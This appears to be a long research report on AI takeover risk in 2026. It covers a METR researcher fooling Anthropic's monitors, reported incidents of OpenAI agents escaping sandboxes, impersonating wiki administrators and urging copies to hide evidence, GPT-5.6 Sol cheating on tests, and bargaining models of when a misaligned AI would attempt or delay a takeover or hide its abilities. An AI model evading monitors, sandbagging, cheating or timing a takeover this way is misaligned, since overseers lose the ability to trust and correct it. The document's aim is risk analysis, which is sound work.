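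To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could. The most advanced models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so companies could in effect read their notes. A new kind of model that could plan without writing anything down would remove this protection, and its odds of a successful takeover could rise sharply even if it was no better at any task.

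The exercise was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, which bound the risk for one month of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about later months, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust soon afterwards.

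METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but doesn't appear to have published a second assessment of the four companies by late November. Its narrower *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

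### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

AI companies increasingly use AI to build and check the next generation of AI, so the quality of their defences depends partly on whether that AI cooperates. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built a mathematical model of this process. It divides the work AI does on new systems into cooperative work, which tends to produce systems that help with oversight, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee and correct.

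The model starts with 5% of AI work being uncooperative. Four rates then do most to determine what happens:

- **Leakage:** how much uncooperative AI the cooperative pool produces by accident.
- **Self-propagation:** how well uncooperative AI reproduces its own tendencies, compared with cooperative AI.
- **Detection:** how quickly humans and cooperative AI learn to spot misbehaviour, compared with how quickly it becomes harder to see.
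- **Repair:** how quickly developers fix the misbehaviour they have spotted.

A simplified version shows how these fit together. Let q be the share of work that is uncooperative, k the leakage rate and f the fraction of uncooperative work that developers catch and correct. If both pools reproduce equally well, the share settles where

q = (1 − f) × [q + k(1 − q)].

The term in square brackets is the uncooperative work carried over from the old pool plus the new leakage, and developers fix a fraction f of it. With 6% leakage, the long-run share is 8% if they fix 40% of the uncooperative work, 19% if they fix 20%, and 35% if they fix 10%. If they fix nothing, even a small leak eventually brings the share to 100%, because no uncooperative work becomes cooperative again.

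In the full model, f also changes. Cooperative AI helps build better monitoring and uncooperative AI gets better at evading it, so a growing uncooperative pool weakens the process that keeps it small. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, but uncooperative AI takes over completely under slightly more pessimistic settings.

EleutherAI treats any path that goes above 10% as high risk, though it calls the exact figure somewhat arbitrary. Changing any one of these would be enough to keep the central path below that line:

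| Change | How large it must be |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | Uncooperative AI less than 70% as effective as cooperative AI |
| More monitoring | About three times as much |
| Faster repair | About six times as fast |

The monitoring figure is uncertain even within the model, since one passage implies that a much smaller natural advantage over evasion would be enough. Even extremely fast repair only lowers the share to about 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't noticed.

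On the central path, starting with a lower share of uncooperative work only delays the same result, because leakage keeps adding more. In Mohseni's model of monitors, by contrast, a population that started on the safe side of the tipping point recovered by itself. EleutherAI concludes that companies can't just aim to be in good shape when they hand AI development over to AI, but have to keep correcting it afterwards.

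Failure in the model is usually smooth, but it can be fast. On the central path, AI's contribution to building AI overtakes the human contribution after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later. EleutherAI ran the model with many combinations of plausible settings, and 35% of the runs ended well. Among the runs where the uncooperative share ended above 20%, the fastest quarter passed that level within about five months of AI's contribution overtaking the human one.

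These figures are not odds of a takeover, because a 25% uncooperative share might produce a takeover or only a lot of bad work. The central estimate also counts all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that passes itself on to later systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true yet. If only a tenth of it is that kind, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The model is better evidence about which changes would help most than about what will happen.

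It also assumes that nobody changes policy as the evidence of misbehaviour grows.

### How companies responded in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to tighten network restrictions and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming training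 on October 1.

This is evidence that defenders respond. OpenAI gave up training time and used AI to find weaknesses before a misbehaving model could, which is how defenders catch up in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. OpenAI also said the tests found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Outside scrutiny improved too. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the misalignment section of its August risk report but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited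 redactions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously and that detailed public reports appear at least every three months. Three months is a long gap between reports on a technology whose strength doubles every four months, but reporting at that pace is much better than waiting for an accident.

But the responses mostly came after something had gone wrong, and the first round didn't prevent another incident. OpenAI's agents got past its isolation measures in July, and another model found a way onto the internet in September. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its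 production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

Some warnings also take a long time to reach the people who could use them. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In late May they were impersonating one of its administrators. The public heard about it in September, although OpenAI seems to have known much earlier. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also coordinated through an improvised message board, so the wiki case could have given other developers a reason to check their own systems for the same behaviour.

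The September pause also gave rivals little advantage. At one doubling every four months, a rival that kept working would have gained only about 6% in 11 days, but in six months it would become 2.8 times as strong. A company's willingness to stop for 11 days is therefore weak evidence that it would stop for six months, and a pause by one company doesn't slow the AI its rivals are building. Governments could require all of them to stop, and they have started to take an interest. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) was given at a hearing on how to protect the country against attacks by AI agents, though a hearing doesn't change what companies are required to do.

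The supply of skilled people also limits defences. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and raises the concern that the number of people able to evaluate AI independently isn't growing quickly enough. Companies can run more copies of an AI monitor whenever they have the computing power, but they can't double the number of experienced investigators every four months. For defences to grow as fast as AI does, AI will have to do most of the defensive work.

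### Relying on AI for defence

Defensive AI adds to human strength only while it works for humans, so the odds of a successful takeover can rise steeply without any AI becoming more capable. Suppose the human side has a strength of 100, of which 80 comes from AI, and the AI side has a strength of 50. If m is 4, an attempted takeover has a 6% chance of success. If a quarter of the defensive AI changes sides, the chance rises to 37%, and if half of it does, to 84%. If all of the defensive AI stopped working but none changed sides, the chance would be about 98%.

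This would matter less if defensive systems failed independently, because half of them would rarely fail at once, but copies of one model are likely to fail together. Monitors can also fail without switching sides. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to sympathise with the agents whose transcripts it was analysing for the Hugging Face investigation.

One way to reduce the risk, which EleutherAI suggests, is to develop new AI with older, better-proven systems that people have had more time to study. But that makes the lag longer. In the earlier example, defenders who used only models at least a year old would face an AI side eight times as strong as their own.

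Older monitors may still be good enough, because defenders have advantages that the example leaves out. They control the computers, can read the agents' reasoning and can limit what each agent can do. An old model that can read a newer one's plans doesn't need to be as clever to notice that something is wrong. How old a monitor can safely be depends on how long those advantages last.

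## What a steep curve does to bargains and to the decision to act

In the bargaining model of war, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, so there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. This makes it hard to explain why wars happen at all. James Fearon offered several explanations in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The one that matters most here is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later.

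The problem arises even if the side that expects to grow stronger sincerely promises generous terms. Once it is stronger, it can get better terms for itself by threatening to fight, and no higher authority can make it keep its promise. The other side can foresee this, and may prefer to fight while its own odds are still good.

### A two-period example

Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes, but fighting destroys 20% of each. For humans, fighting might mean trying to shut the AI down while it resists. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning in the first period, fighting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 for humans.

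The most the AI can offer humans today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period its chance of winning will be p, and it can then hold out for a deal that gives humans only what they would get by fighting, 0.8 × (1 − p). Humans therefore prefer to fight now if

1.44 > 1 + 0.8 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 45%.

If the next step in capability raises the AI's odds to 30%, peace can be worth as much as 1.56 to humans, so a deal is possible. If the curve is steep and the same step raises the odds to 70%, peace is worth at most 1.24, and humans prefer to fight. Both sides would do better if the AI promised humans half of the second prize and kept its promise. Humans would then get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, while fighting now gives the AI only 0.16. But an AI with a 70% chance of winning could keep 0.76 of the second prize, so humans have no reason to believe the promise.

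The cut-off is 45% if the AI sets the later terms. If humans set them, they need to give the AI only what it could get by fighting, and the cut-off rises to 70%.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If fighting destroys 20% of the prize, the game has no end date, and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, a single jump of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make bargaining fail. A 25-point jump moves 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 of the prize from one side to the other, which equals what peace saves. This limit applies even if humans set the terms.

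The same rule applies to the advantage of striking first. If the AI wins 40% of the time when it attacks first but only 10% when humans do, it wants at least 0.32 of the prize to keep the peace, and humans want at least 0.72. These shares add up to more than 1, so each side does better by attacking first, even if the AI never becomes more capable. Surprise could matter a great deal in a conflict with AI, since humans might need to cut the power before the AI copies itself elsewhere.

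Powell also describes a different route to war, in which peace fails because defence costs too much. If the AI's odds stay at 10%, humans can keep the peace by conceding 0.08 of the prize per period. That leaves them 0.92, which is 0.20 more than the 0.72 they would get from fighting. If holding the odds at 10% costs more than that 0.20 per period in monitoring and security, humans would rather try to remove the threat for good. A steeper curve could raise defence spending, because each advance in AI would require more defensive work to offset.

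### Smooth progress can still be too fast

Goldstein argues that power shifts are especially likely between humans and AI because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own improvement. He gives several historical cases of a declining power acting early, including Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Fast shifts are dangerous partly because they leave the declining side less time to find allies, build up its strength or reach an accommodation. He suggests that discontinuous shifts may be among the most dangerous, because Fearon showed that rational states can avoid war when power shifts continuously.

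*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain over territory, where holding more territory also makes a state stronger. If a little more territory always changes the odds of winning a war only a little, the states never fight. One of them makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other prefers to give in. If the odds jump at some point, for example when an army gets across a river, the states may fight instead. In the original model, a jump of any size can be enough to cause a war, but Powell shows that this result depends on the losses from war becoming trivial compared with an endless future. If war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the jump has to be large, so the limit of 25 points applies again.

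This supports Goldstein's claim less than it seems to. The states in Fearon's model can always make the next concession smaller, because the odds depend on what one side concedes. But a success curve relates the odds to AI capability, which keeps rising whether or not anyone has agreed to it, so a smooth curve doesn't help much if capability rises quickly.

Suppose there is no end date, both sides value next year's prize at 90% of this year's, and the AI sets the terms. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning, fighting now is worth 7.2 to humans. Waiting a year is worth at most 7.48, minus 0.072 for every percentage point the AI's odds rise in that year. Humans therefore prefer to fight now if they expect the AI's odds to rise by more than about four points over the year. At odds of 50%, the threshold is about eight points because humans have less to gain from fighting, so the pressure to act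 early is greatest near the bottom of the curve.

Even the flattest of the measured slopes that this report earlier converted into months implies a rise of about 13 points a year at the slower pace of progress. That would be too fast for a bargain to hold, even if humans set the terms. By keeping quiet for six years and then fighting, the AI could secure about 3.65 of a total worth 10. Humans would be left with at most 6.35, less than the 7.2 they expect from fighting at once. So in this example, humans prefer to fight whether the curve is gradual or steep, even without a discontinuity.

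The result depends on how much the fight destroys. If it destroyed half of the prize instead of a fifth, humans who set the terms would do better by keeping the peace, even with the same slope. As economies come to rely on AI, shutting it down will destroy more, so a preventive shutdown will become less attractive. That makes peace more likely, but AI systems could also safely demand more.

Some bargains themselves change the balance of power between humans and AI. Goldstein's examples are allowing an AI to improve itself and giving humans control of an off-switch. An AI that improves itself will be stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepts an off-switch will be weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. Based on Fearon's model, there might be one, since humans could allow improvement in small amounts and stop if the AI broke its side of the deal. An off-switch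 is harder to divide because it either works or it doesn't.

We can't learn much from past human wars about how often this mechanism would operate with AI. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid shifts in economic power between states exceedingly rare. If AI progresses as fast as recent measurements suggest, such shifts would be normal, and there is little history to show how people would react to them.

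Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the two-period example, the winner keeps the second prize by assumption. But if humans shut down every dangerous AI today, another developer could train a new one next year. Humans would gain nothing by fighting early if victory secured only the first prize, so a preventive shutdown makes sense only if they can also stop others from rebuilding dangerous AIs.

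### When humans would halt development

Humans can also stop making AI more powerful, which is less drastic than fighting. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first, humans can halt development and keep the current bargain. If they continue, the two sides strike a new bargain, and by then the AI may be more capable, less dependent on humans, better at bargaining and more able to harm them. Humans halt if the new bargain would leave them worse off than the current one.

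For example, suppose the current bargain gives humans 60 and the AI 40, and continued development would raise the total to 300. If humans expect to get 15% of the new total, or 45, they halt development. Both sides would be better off if development continued and humans got 25%, which would give humans 75 and the AI 225. Halting gives up most of the possible gains, and humans do it only because the AI can't commit to giving them 25%.

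Any increase in the AI's independence or bargaining power makes the later bargain worse for humans, so if they would stop development before a small increase, they would also stop before a larger one. On a steep curve, they might therefore have to stop before building a model only slightly more capable than one they were happy to build.

A credible promise would solve the problem. Mohseni recommends setting up ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt development, because an already powerful AI would use its power to influence the terms. Any such arrangement would also have to hold against an AI that could later outthink whoever enforces it, and nobody has shown how to build one that would.

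### The odds at which an AI would act

An AI has its own decision to make, and it might not attempt a takeover even when its chances are good. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* breaks the decision into five factors:

- how much the AI values its best peaceful option;
- how much it values the world it would control after a takeover;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, such as lying or killing;
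- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares this to an employee deciding whether to steal about $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to leave her old life behind. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about stealing and how much she fears getting caught.

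If a successful takeover is worth S to the AI after subtracting what it dislikes about the path, failure is worth F and the best peaceful option is worth B, an AI that weighs outcomes in this way attempts a takeover once its chance of success exceeds

(B − F) / (S − F).

With S at 100, F at 0 and B at 50, the cut-off is 50%. Humans could raise it to 80% by making peace worth 80 to the AI, by making failure as bad as −150, or by giving the AI scruples that reduce the value of success to 62.5. Carlsmith thinks much AI alignment research has focused too heavily on extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or one they could contain regardless of its motives. He expects combinations of good motives and limited options to remain useful, much as societies prevent theft both by making it risky and by teaching children that it is wrong.

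The shape of the success curve determines how long a higher cut-off delays a takeover attempt. If the AI's time horizon doubles every four months and its risk of failure is constant for each hour of work, its odds of success take about 6.5 months to rise from 50% to 80%. On the flatter slope measured for Opus 4.5, they take about 14 months. Under the ratio form of the contest formula, with human defences fixed and the AI side's strength doubling every four months, the same rise takes eight months if m is 1 and two months if m is 4. The same offer to the AI could therefore delay an attempt by more than a year or by only a couple of months.

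A bargain could require humans to give up a lot. If the AI's satisfaction is proportional to its share of resources and a takeover would destroy 20% of them, humans have to give it 40% of the world's resources to set the cut-off at 50%, and 64% to set it at 80%. Under constant risk, gaining those 6.5 months would mean giving the AI almost another quarter of the world's resources for as long as the deal lasted. An AI that could get most of what it wanted from 1% of the world's resources would need far less.

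Raising the cut-off further adds more time per percentage point, because the curve flattens near the top. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 8.5 months under constant risk. But a deal like this delays an attempt without ruling one out. Once the AI is almost certain to succeed, it would act even if takeover were only slightly better for it than its best peaceful option.

### When an AI would wait

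An AI whose odds have passed the cut-off may still do better by waiting. If it has a 60% chance now and expects a 90% chance next year, it should wait unless it thinks the risk of losing its opportunity in the meantime is more than one in three. On a more gradual curve, where its odds would rise only to 65%, a risk of about 8% would be enough to make it act now. A steep curve therefore gives the AI more reason to wait, which makes it more likely that the first attempt humans face will have a high chance of success.

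This assumes that the same AI will benefit from the better odds. A model doesn't become more capable when its developer trains a successor. If the successor will share its goals, the current model can leave the attempt to the successor. If the successor will have different goals, the current model may expect to lose both its opportunity and its influence. Its peaceful option might then be worth 10 instead of 50, which would lower the cut-off in the earlier example from 50% to 10%.

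Developers who replace their models every few months could therefore provoke takeover attempts that will probably fail. These attempts would be dangerous, but easier to defeat than a patient AI's, and they would provide warnings that a patient AI wouldn't. Developers could make such attempts less likely by promising to respect some of a model's wishes after its replacement, provided the model had good reason to believe the promise, but this might also remove the warnings.

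Humans' incentive to act early can weaken an AI's incentive to wait. Goldstein points out that a rising power may strike first if it expects a preventive attack. Similarly, an AI that would have waited for better odds might attempt a takeover with a 20% chance of success if it learned that humans planned to shut it down the next month.

### Pacing power instead of capability

Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to avoid dangerous power shifts. But equal steps in capability can produce very unequal shifts in power, so the same cap could be needlessly strict on one part of the curve and much too loose on another. The table shows how much progress each rise in the odds requires under constant risk, assuming the time horizon doubles every four months.

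| Rise in the odds of success | Doublings of the time horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 10% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 80% to 90% | 1.1 | 4.3 |

A developer who wanted each new model to add no more than ten percentage points to the odds of a takeover would have to take the smallest steps when the odds are between about 30% and 40%. A step that was harmless at the bottom of the curve would be far too large there. On this curve, a release worth one doubling adds at most 25 points, but one worth two doublings can raise the odds from 16% to 63%.

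Smaller releases help if people use the time between them to examine each model, strengthen defences or renegotiate, and if they are prepared to stop. That would bring AI development closer to Fearon's model, in which the sides can adjust how much power changes hands at each step. Releases only days apart don't help much, because they leave too little time for these responses.

Developers can also limit a power shift without limiting capability. They could give a new model fewer permissions than its predecessor, run fewer copies of it, or delay its release until defences improve enough to offset its greater capability.

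The main difficulty is that developers would have to know roughly where they were on the curve. If the steep part depends on a single ability the AI still lacks, keeping increases in a general capability score small might not protect them either.

### Divided sides, unknown odds and aligned AI

Talk of bargaining between "humans" and "the AI" assumes two unified sides, but neither side may be unified. Goldstein answers the objection that divided AIs couldn't fight by arguing that they would need only enough collective action to compete with human states, not a government of their own, and that they might fight something more like a civil or guerrilla war. But this doesn't show that they could keep a deal. An AI that signs an agreement can't bind its successors or another company's models. On the human side, the company that profits from a more powerful AI might refuse to halt when everyone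 else wants it to.

A takeover can also be less attractive if AIs with different goals have to share the gains. With four such groups, success might be worth 25 to each instead of 100. A group with a peaceful option worth only 20 would then need more than an 80% chance of success to prefer a takeover. Carlsmith adds that even copies of one model might not share goals, since each could want power for itself.

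Neither side would know the odds precisely. In a single round of bargaining, if humans think the AI has a 10% chance of winning, they will give it at most 0.28 of the prize to avoid a fight. If the AI thinks it has a 50% chance, it will demand at least 0.4. No deal satisfies both, although they would reach one if they agreed about the odds. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely because nobody has seen a war between humans and AI, the two sides may reason differently, and many people will assume that AI could never be more than a docile tool.

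A steep curve makes these disagreements worse because small differences in estimated capability become large differences in estimated odds. Under constant risk, two estimates of the AI's time horizon that differ by a factor of two can imply odds up to 25 percentage points apart, which is just enough to eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. With a factor of four, the gap can be up to 47 points.

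Uncertainty can also lead humans to choose peace. Suppose they think the next model has a one-in-three chance of raising the AI's odds from 10% to 70%, and a two-in-three chance of changing nothing. The average is 30%, so in the two-period example they would choose peace and continue development. A third of the time, they would then face the 70% odds they would have fought to avoid.

If the AI is aligned, meaning that it wants what humans want, there may be no conflict to bargain over. In Mohseni's model, humans continue development when the AI cares about them enough, even if it is about to become much more powerful. But humans have to decide based on what they believe about the AI, and a capable AI might hide what it can do. In the two-period example with later odds of 70%, humans would keep the peace if they saw at least a 26% chance that the AI would leave them the whole second prize,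 assuming fighting now was still worth 1.44 to them. That threshold is low, and a misaligned AI that expected its odds to rise would have a strong incentive to convince humans that the chance was at least that high.

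## Can tests show where the curve steepens?

AI models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, so researchers have long faced a smaller version of the problem of finding where the success curve steepens.

### Sudden gains on benchmarks

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

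Failures were hard to interpret too. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics that mark an answer as simply right or wrong. Errors compound across the digits of an answer as they do across the steps of a plan, so a model that gets each digit right half the time gets only about 3% of five-digit answers right. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

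Small tests add to the illusion. A model that is right 0.2% of the time will probably score zero on 100 questions, but should get about 20 right out of 10,000. With larger tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance at arithmetic.

Scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump, though. Wei and colleagues had already called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues could remove some of those jumps by giving credit for the probability a model assigned to the right option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can improve such a score without learning which answer goes with which question. It found that abilities appear once a model's average error in predicting text falls to a certain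 threshold. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that threshold remains under continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also describes several tasks, including modular arithmetic, where jumps remained after a change of metric.

Giving partial credit on tests could help people forecast a rise in the odds of a successful takeover, but it wouldn't make the rise more gradual. Suppose a plan has 32 equally hard steps, and each new model halves the error rate of the last. A model that gets 80% of steps right would complete the plan in 0.08% of its attempts, so a tester who counted only full successes would probably see none. The next three models would succeed in 3%, 19% and 44% of attempts. A tester who measured individual steps and knew the trend could have predicted all three figures, unless the plan had a hard step that the test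 left out.

### Forecasting a jump

Researchers have since found ways to predict some sudden gains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two. PassUntil measures very small success rates in small models and uses them to predict how often a larger model will succeed. Another method trains small models on a task to make the ability appear earlier, then uses the size of that shift to estimate when the ability would appear without the extra training. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) weights some prediction errors more than others, and its fitted S-shaped curve predicted how well larger models would do.

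Forecasts of specific abilities are still much noisier than forecasts of average prediction error. One reason is that further training after the initial stage can bring out a model's latent abilities, so models built with similar compute can perform very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates an upper boundary on performance instead of a typical score. The upper boundary seems more useful for safety, since a developer needs to know what a model could do after further training.

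Chance also affects when a model gains an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models that differed only in their random starting point gained the same ability at different times. Larger models gained abilities earlier on average, and some of the smallest never gained them. A developer who trains only one very large model can't average over several runs, so even a good forecast may give only a range.

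Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to narrow the range by watching for an internal precursor during each run. A simple version of the warning sign gave false alarms on all ten runs in which the ability could not develop, but a stricter version gave none. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models and abilities whose precursors are already known. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for the ability to take over.

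### What current measurements can distinguish

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain a leading model's position on the curve can be. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. METR (2026) got very different time horizons depending on how it counted the attempts where Sol cheated. The last column below converts each horizon into the chance of completing one 37.5-hour plan, assuming a constant risk of failure.

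| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 69% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 90% |

The same test results could therefore put Sol at either the bottom or the top of the steep part of the curve for this plan. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

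A shortage of long tasks makes this worse. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Estimates also change with the choice of tasks. METR's January 2026 update to its task set raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

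A plan with hundreds of steps depends on very high reliability, which is hard to measure for a different reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with each doubling. The steady rise is reassuring for estimates about longer plans, as long as it continues beyond the tasks in the data.

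METR published new results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models lag on judgement. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful. If a takeover depends more on judgement than on programming, the steep part of the curve may be further away than it appears from programming tests.

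Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmark extrapolations imply, and that the gap is growing. But public tests can understate what AI can do, because they exclude unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is much less clear from public models alone.

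### When an AI gains by looking weaker

All these measurements are misleading if an AI deliberately does badly. Mohseni models an AI that is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it at some loss to itself, and testers may detect the concealment. Humans then decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue.

If humans would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, it gains nothing by scoring honestly. If it values continuing to run at V, and testers detect concealment with probability η, it does better by hiding its ability whenever it loses less than (1 − η)V by doing so. For example, if V is 100 and η is 20%, it does better by hiding whenever that loss is below 80.

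An aligned AI has the same incentive to hide its abilities. It may know that it would benefit people, but they can't tell, so they would halt it anyway. In the model, every highly capable AI tries to look weak, and catching one doing so is no evidence that it is misaligned. An AI has reason to hide only the abilities that would get it halted, so testing fails at the level where humans most need an answer.

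The result holds only if capability and alignment are independent, the expected harm from a highly capable AI outweighs its benefits to humans, and highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans still accept low-scoring AIs. Suppose a less capable AI is worth 1 to humans, a highly capable one is worth −10 on average, and the chance of detection is 20%. Humans then accept low-scoring AIs only if no more than one AI in nine is highly capable. Above that share, they would halt low-scoring AIs too, so highly capable AIs would no longer benefit from hiding and would not all do so.

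An AI's incentive to hide its capabilities also depends somewhat on its goals. An AI that strongly disliked deceiving people might perform honestly on tests even if it expected a high score to get it halted. Mohseni advises against halting AI on the basis of capability alone, and humans can weaken the incentive to hide by responding to high scores with stronger safeguards instead of a shutdown.

Mohseni cites work by van der Weij and colleagues (2025), who got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. This shows that models are able to underperform, but not that they do so without prompting. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but also found many cases of cheating. Cheating, which GPT-5.6 Sol also did, would make a model look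 stronger, whereas Mohseni's result predicts that an AI that fears being halted would make itself look weaker.

Still, METR reports that Sol reasoned about its test environment, and that incidents at OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR might become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

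### The gap between hiding and winning

Greenblatt describes a related problem with AIs that scheme, meaning they pursue their own goals while hiding them from people. Suppose scheming AIs can reliably avoid detection above one level of capability, but can take over only above a much higher level. People can then study only schemers below the first level, and whatever people learn from them has to hold for AIs all the way up to the second.

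The schemers that people catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are bad at hiding. Schemers that are almost able to hide reliably would be more informative, but people would miss many of them. If a new training method made visible scheming disappear, researchers couldn't easily tell whether it had removed the scheming or improved the hiding. The most capable models are also expensive to train, so there may be few distinct schemers to study.

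An alignment researcher who debated this with Greenblatt thought people would notice a growing tendency to act covertly well before any AI can take over, because developers release a long series of gradually improving models into more and more real-world settings, where it should show up. He found it implausible that a model would want only to take over and would wait for a distant successor to do it.

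How much warning people get depends largely on whether successive models are allies. If the models have different goals, some will take risks early or accept deals, and people will learn from those cases. Greenblatt's scenario assumes that schemers are fairly well allied, and he calls it relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. His critic is right that gradual change gives people more chances to notice a problem. But if models' ability to hide scheming grows faster than their tendency to scheme, people could see fewer signs of it while the problem gets worse.

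Concealed capability would make the gap more dangerous. If capability tests still worked, developers would at least know when their models might be able to hide scheming reliably, and could stop treating an absence of visible scheming as evidence of safety.

### Observations that would separate the views

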